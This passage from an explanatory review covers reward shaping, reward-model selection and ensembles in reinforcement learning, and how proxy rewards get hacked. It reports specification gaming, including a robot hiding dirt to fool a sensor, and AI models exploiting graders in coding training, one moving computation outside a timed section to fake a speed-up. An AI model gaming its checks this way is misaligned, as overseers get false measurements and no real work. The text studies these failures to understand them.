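Rescaling each reward separately doesn't solve the problem of groups in which every answer is wrong, because the length reward still gets a full-sized advantage there. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LightningRL* with a reward for speed in models that produce several tokens at once. They rescaled speed and correctness separately and discarded any group without a correct answer.

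Even a bonus given only for short correct answers can still greatly reduce accuracy. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this bonus in two training runs on a model that initially scored 88.8 percent on a maths benchmark. After one run, the model scored 84.4 percent and used 59 percent fewer tokens, but after the other it scored only 59.6 percent. Three further runs that also scored wrong answers by length all collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01.

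The paper attributes those three collapses to penalising long wrong answers. The evidence is weak, because one of the two runs without such a penalty also collapsed. The printed reward formula also contradicts this explanation, since it gives longer wrong answers a higher score. The paper's remedy, which reduces the bonus when accuracy drops, cut the number of tokens by 62 percent and kept accuracy close to the original model's.

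### Does potential-based shaping still work?

Potential-based shaping can cancel out under GRPO. With no discounting and a potential of zero at the end, the shaping rewards over a whole answer add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. All the answers in a group share that prompt, so subtracting the group average removes the shaping completely. The best policy stays the same, but the shaping doesn't help the model learn it.

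Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, avoid this by deliberately giving up the guarantee. They train models on long computing tasks, such as repairing a company's damaged sales database. Because they generate each task from a hidden correct version, a program can check how much of the work is right after every turn. The result is a progress score Φ between 0 and 1, and the total reward is

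1 if the finished work passes, plus 0.25 × final Φ

They keep the final potential instead of setting it to zero, so attempts that all fail can still earn different rewards. This matters because a model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group 66 percent of the time, and a model that succeeds on 1 percent will do so 92 percent of the time.

A successful attempt always earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so a failed attempt never outscores a successful one. But a policy that never succeeds can earn a higher average reward than one that sometimes does. Suppose one policy succeeds a tenth of the time and otherwise makes no progress, while another never succeeds but always reaches Φ = 0.9. Their average rewards are 0.125 and 0.225, so training favours the second. The researchers acknowledge that such reversals can happen and derive limits on when they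 do.

After training, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 28 percent of the tasks on a demanding benchmark within five attempts, 65 percent more than before. Its score matched those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The model was trained with both new tasks and the progress reward, so the improvement doesn't establish how much the progress reward contributed.

Another option is to credit each step only with the rewards that follow it. The shaping rewards then sum to −Φ(sₜ), which doesn't depend on what the model does next. Shen and colleagues show why such a term leaves the average policy update unchanged. The term can still make updates less noisy if Φ predicts the return well.

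*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that the best actions stay the same in this setting under the usual conditions on the final potential and the discount factor. Working systems often lack this guarantee. *TACO* (2026) uses a potential-based reward for tool use that improves the model's chance of a correct answer. But it applies the reward to whole answers under GRPO's rescaling and can only estimate the value of each state, so the paper calls its proof a soundness argument, not a guarantee for the full system. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the potential-based formula as a model of a good step reward and claims no formal guarantee.

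Step-by-step rewards without a guarantee have had mixed results. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards each search query for the information it adds. It averaged 1.6 points more on seven question-answering benchmarks than the best method that rewarded only whole attempts. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), rewards for each turn made little difference on simple tool calls and lowered accuracy on longer conversations from 35.6 to 33.0 percent. The paper calls its turn-level version naive because the advantages don't average to zero.

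### Choosing among reward models

For many requests, such as writing a story, no program can check the answer, so developers use reward models trained on people's preferences. Different reward models are good at different subjects, and they often disagree.

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses a bandit algorithm to choose one of four reward models for each batch of prompts, based on a numerical summary of the prompts. The language model writes 30 answers to each prompt, the chosen reward model ranks them, and the language model trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The bandit then updates its estimate of how useful that reward model is for similar prompts.

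The table gives average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of all four reward models' scores | 73.7% |
| Random choice for each batch | 74.7% |
| Reward model with the best published ranking | 74.9% |
| Pairs on which the reward models most agree | 75.4% |
| LASeR | 76.3% |

Training with LASeR also took half as long as training with averaged scores, because LASeR runs only one reward model per batch. Choosing a reward model at random beat averaging by a point, so part of LASeR's lead comes simply from using one reward model at a time.

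The reward given to LASeR's bandit is a weak point. ORSO's bandit, which chose among reward functions for robots, measured success on the main task. LASeR's bandit instead favours reward models that lead to a low *training loss*, meaning the language model easily learns their preferences. Those preferences could still be wrong. On the reasoning tasks, the loss is also lower when the language model already assigns high probability to the preferred answers, which favours reward models whose preferences match what it already tends to produce.

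Several methods from 2026 keep all the rewards and adjust their weights during training. Zhai and colleagues added one of them, SAW, to GDPO. This raised average accuracy on database queries from 71.6 to 72.2 percent for the larger model but lowered it from 67.3 to 65.9 percent for the smaller one.

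## What if the main reward is itself a proxy?

A *proxy objective* is a measurable reward that stands in for what the designer wants, such as a game score, a sensor reading, a set of software tests or a reward model trained on people's preferences. Policy-invariant shaping preserves the best policies under the main reward, including any that exploit a mistake in it. Good shaping may therefore help an agent find the exploit sooner.

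### Faithful shaping of a faulty reward

Suppose an agent starts in a corridor. The real goal is three steps to the left and gives a reward of 10. A faulty sensor ten steps to the right gives a reward of 30, although nobody wants the agent to go there. Reaching either one ends the episode. At γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 from the start and the sensor is worth 0.9⁹ × 30, or about 11.6, so the best policy under the main reward is to go to the sensor.

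An agent that wanders at random reaches the real goal before the sensor 77 percent of the time, and may not discover the sensor until much later. If we add the ideal potential that Ng, Harada and Russell suggested, which is the optimal value function of the main reward, a first step towards the real goal earns −2.2 and a first step towards the sensor earns 0. The agent then has a reason to head for the sensor from the first move.

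In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a less artificial case. A simulated robot works on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. The main reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so hiding dirt raises the score as much as removing it.

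Ordinary exploration found too little reward for the robot to learn either method in a practical amount of training. Osei therefore added potential-based shaping, using the distance to the nearest dirt or, when the robot was carrying some, to the bin and then the next dirt. Osei chose this form so that the shaping could not add a second error to the sensor's. (The paper doesn't mention setting the potential to zero when an episode ends, so the guarantee may be only approximate.)

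After 500 episodes, the robot covered two cells, delivered nothing, and scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor. The potential rewarded it for approaching the bin with dirt on board, but this gave it no long-run reason to prefer delivery. Osei didn't train an unshaped robot for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure how much sooner shaping led to the exploit.

### Shaping that corrects the main reward

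In the corridor, a potential based on distance to the real goal would send the agent the right way at first, but going to the sensor would still be the best policy, and a thorough learner would eventually find it. A plain bonus of 5 for entering the real goal would change the best policy, because the goal would then be worth 0.9² × 15, or about 12.2.

That bonus breaks policy invariance, which the designer should want here because the shaping signal contains information about their intent that the main reward lacks. Fading the bonus out, or having a program adjust it to raise the main return, would make the sensor the best option again. Hu and colleagues' program did something similar when it learned to ignore a limit on the force at a robot's joints. HEPO's constraint would not protect such a signal either, because it also measures success by the main return.

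Osei's remedy for the cleaning robot is a signal of this kind. The robot loses 2 points whenever it covers dirt, and another 2 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The sensor gives it 1 point for covering a cell, so it now loses 1 point overall each time it does. Osei also recorded demonstrations of real cleaning and used them for half of every training batch.

| | Shaped sensor reward | With penalty and demonstrations |
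|---|---|---|
| Sensor score (out of 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt delivered (out of 4) | 0 | 2 |

The sensor can't distinguish the two robots, although only the second did any cleaning. These figures come from one layout and one final run of each robot. The second robot also had demonstrations and trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations and the robot slid back towards its old performance, which suggests that the demonstrations mattered a good deal.

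The paper's account of the runs also contains two small errors. It says the second robot never abandoned dirt, but it records a cost of 1 for a run with no covering, which means the robot ended the episode holding an undelivered unit. Both robots must have started with a sensor score of 20, and both finished at 23, but the paper records a rise of only 2 for the first.

Osei proves that in this grid world, over any episode,

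rise in sensor score = dirt delivered + dirt covered or still on board

The last term is the cost that the penalty uses, so the cost exactly measures the gap between the proxy and the real aim. But that means anyone who can measure the cost can calculate the true reward by subtracting it from the sensor score. The remedy worked because the designer already knew both ways of cheating and could detect them. If the designer knows only some of the ways to cheat, blocking one may lead the agent to use another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the same problem arises with language models, where mitigations aimed at a single bias redirect the optimisation pressure.

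### Hackable rewards

When is it safe to optimise a proxy at all? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If one reward is the proxy and the other is the true reward, an agent could then switch to a policy that the proxy ranks higher and do worse at the real task.

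In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room.

The two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 under both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward, so the proxy gives the worse policy the higher score.

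Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every task with finitely many states and actions. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. This remains true when considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and small changes in the policy's probabilities can shift those frequencies in every possible direction. Unless one of the two exceptions applies, some shift will raise one return and lower the other. With a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy that ranks them differently always exists.

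Potential-based shaping doesn't change how a reward ranks policies, so exactly the same pairs of policies make a proxy hackable, in Skalse and colleagues' sense, with or without the shaping. The shaping can change only which policies the agent finds and when it finds them.

The paper acknowledges that its definition is strict. It counts a dishwashing proxy as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although no robot is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may also work well in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, in which reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards its method repairs meet this weaker standard.

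### Stronger agents and harder optimisation

In 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested nine proxy rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-glucose control. The true reward fell for five of the proxies, and for four of those it dropped suddenly as the neural network grew. It fell for one of the four proxies that had the right aims but weighted them wrongly, and for four of the five that measured something else or only part of the system.

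In one of the traffic tasks, cars joined a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their car into the traffic, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road. This left the car's passengers stuck but let the cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, keep their speed.

Longer training had a similar effect in the Atari game, where one proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell. Shaping that speeds up learning might make such a fall happen sooner, though the study didn't test this.

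For language models, more recent theory explains exactly why harder optimisation makes a faulty reward more harmful. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the original model's behaviour (the *KL penalty*). The best policy under this combined objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this to calculate the effect of an error in r. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model overrates one by 1 point. Training makes the overrated answer 2.7 times as likely as the other at λ = 1, and 148 times as likely at λ = 0.2.

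AI companies have also reported signs of reward hacking during training. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about 24 percent of training episodes in high-risk coding environments contained hidden awareness of being graded. The summary describes 6 percent as actively exploitative. Cheating the grader was especially likely in these environments, so the figures don't apply to training as a whole.

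OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on a related behaviour, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning may not lead to cheating. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest, describes a clearer case from an evaluation of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. When asked to make training code run faster, the model moved the computation into a function outside the timed section, which improved the measured speed without making the code more efficient.

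### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent could treat the reward it receives as a clue to what the designer wants, instead of as a definition. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind. The probability of writing a reward r̃ when the true reward is r\* is then proportional to

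exp(β × true return of the behaviour that r̃ produces in training)

where β is higher for more skilled designers. The agent uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the written reward to a probability distribution over true rewards.

In a test by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The robot later meets lava, which the designer forgot about. The training map had no lava, so a reward of −10, 0 or 10 for lava would have led to the same behaviour there, and the robot has no evidence to choose between them. If it planned with the average of the three, it would treat lava as harmless. They have it plan for the worst plausible reward instead, so it goes round the lava.

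This robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, but less well when the robot first had to classify every cell as one of the terrains it already knew. One drawback is that the robot would avoid an unexpected benefit, such as a pot of gold, just as carefully. The tests used small grid worlds, and the model assumes that designers' mistakes are random, whereas real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

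Potential-based shaping in the written reward makes no difference to this method, provided that the potential is zero at the end of each episode. The agent infers the designer's aims from the behaviour that the reward produces in training, and such shaping doesn't alter that behaviour. A plain bonus that changed this behaviour could mislead the agent about those aims.

The same idea gives another way to combine several rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats all of them as evidence about one underlying reward. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, consider what to do when the sources conflict. In one of their examples, Alice tells an assistant that she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked cheap ones. Her request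 suggests a weight of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, and her past bookings suggest the reverse. The table shows the total penalty for each flight, so lower is better.

| Flight | What she says | What she usually books | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 50 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 35 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 40 |
| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 50 |

Averaging the two sources leads the assistant to book the $2 flight, which neither source ranks first, and hides the conflict between them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the assistant should keep a range of possible rewards, including some that favour each of the four flights, and ask Alice before booking. They tested their method only in a toy environment. They point out that any such method must trade caution against usefulness, because the more it relies on what the sources agree about, the less it protects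 against both being wrong.

### Ensembles of reward models

If every signal in a shaping ensemble is potential-based, the members share the same optimal policies, and enough experience of the main reward can lead them to favour the same actions. An ensemble of learned reward models has no such reward to correct it. Each member is a fixed estimate of what people want, and training a language model for longer doesn't improve these estimates. It may instead lead the language model to answers unlike any in the preference data, where the estimates are less reliable.

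In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) measured how much such an ensemble helps. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, which gave them a known target. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its judgements, varying only the random seed, and in some tests they flipped a quarter of the judgements to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Here are two invented answers scored by each rule.

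| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second answer | 2.5 from each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The average prefers the first answer because of one high score that may be a mistake. The two cautious rules prefer the second.

In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the program kept the one with the highest score. *Overoptimisation* is when the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls. The cautious rules showed none, but the average did when some of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which significantly reduced performance.

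Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and found errors that were harder to remove. They compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, the members shared their *pretraining* (the long first stage of training on general text) and differed only in the later training on preferences. In the other, each member was pretrained separately. They used the reward models to choose among candidate summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the original model's summary in 85.3 percent of cases for a single reward model, 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 percent for one with separate pretraining.

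Even in the more diverse ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. About 8 percent of the answers in the assistant's preference data were in list form, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages. When the researchers trained a model for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models in an ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores didn't prevent them.

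The different data may partly explain why Coste and colleagues got better results. They flipped labels at random, and averaging five models can remove much of that noise. A general preference for longer summaries, by contrast, biases every model in the same direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the trained model's true reward approaches what it would get by training on the average reward of all possible members. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members as independent errors cancel, but any bias the members share remains.

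Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. For J judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ,

effective number = J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalent numbers may be higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge. They prove that random noise in that judge looks exactly like an error shared by all the others.

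On maths problems with known answers, choosing answers by the average score of five judges, rather than the score of one, raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. More complicated ways of combining the scores didn't clearly beat the average.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives one answer an 8 and another a 6, the first may be better, or the two may be equally good and every judge may overrate the first by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, so measuring disagreement between judges doesn't help. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a test that the answer has to pass.

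*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on school maths problems without that evidence, using the combined judgement of several models as the reward. Training was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which the researchers could detect because they had the correct answers.
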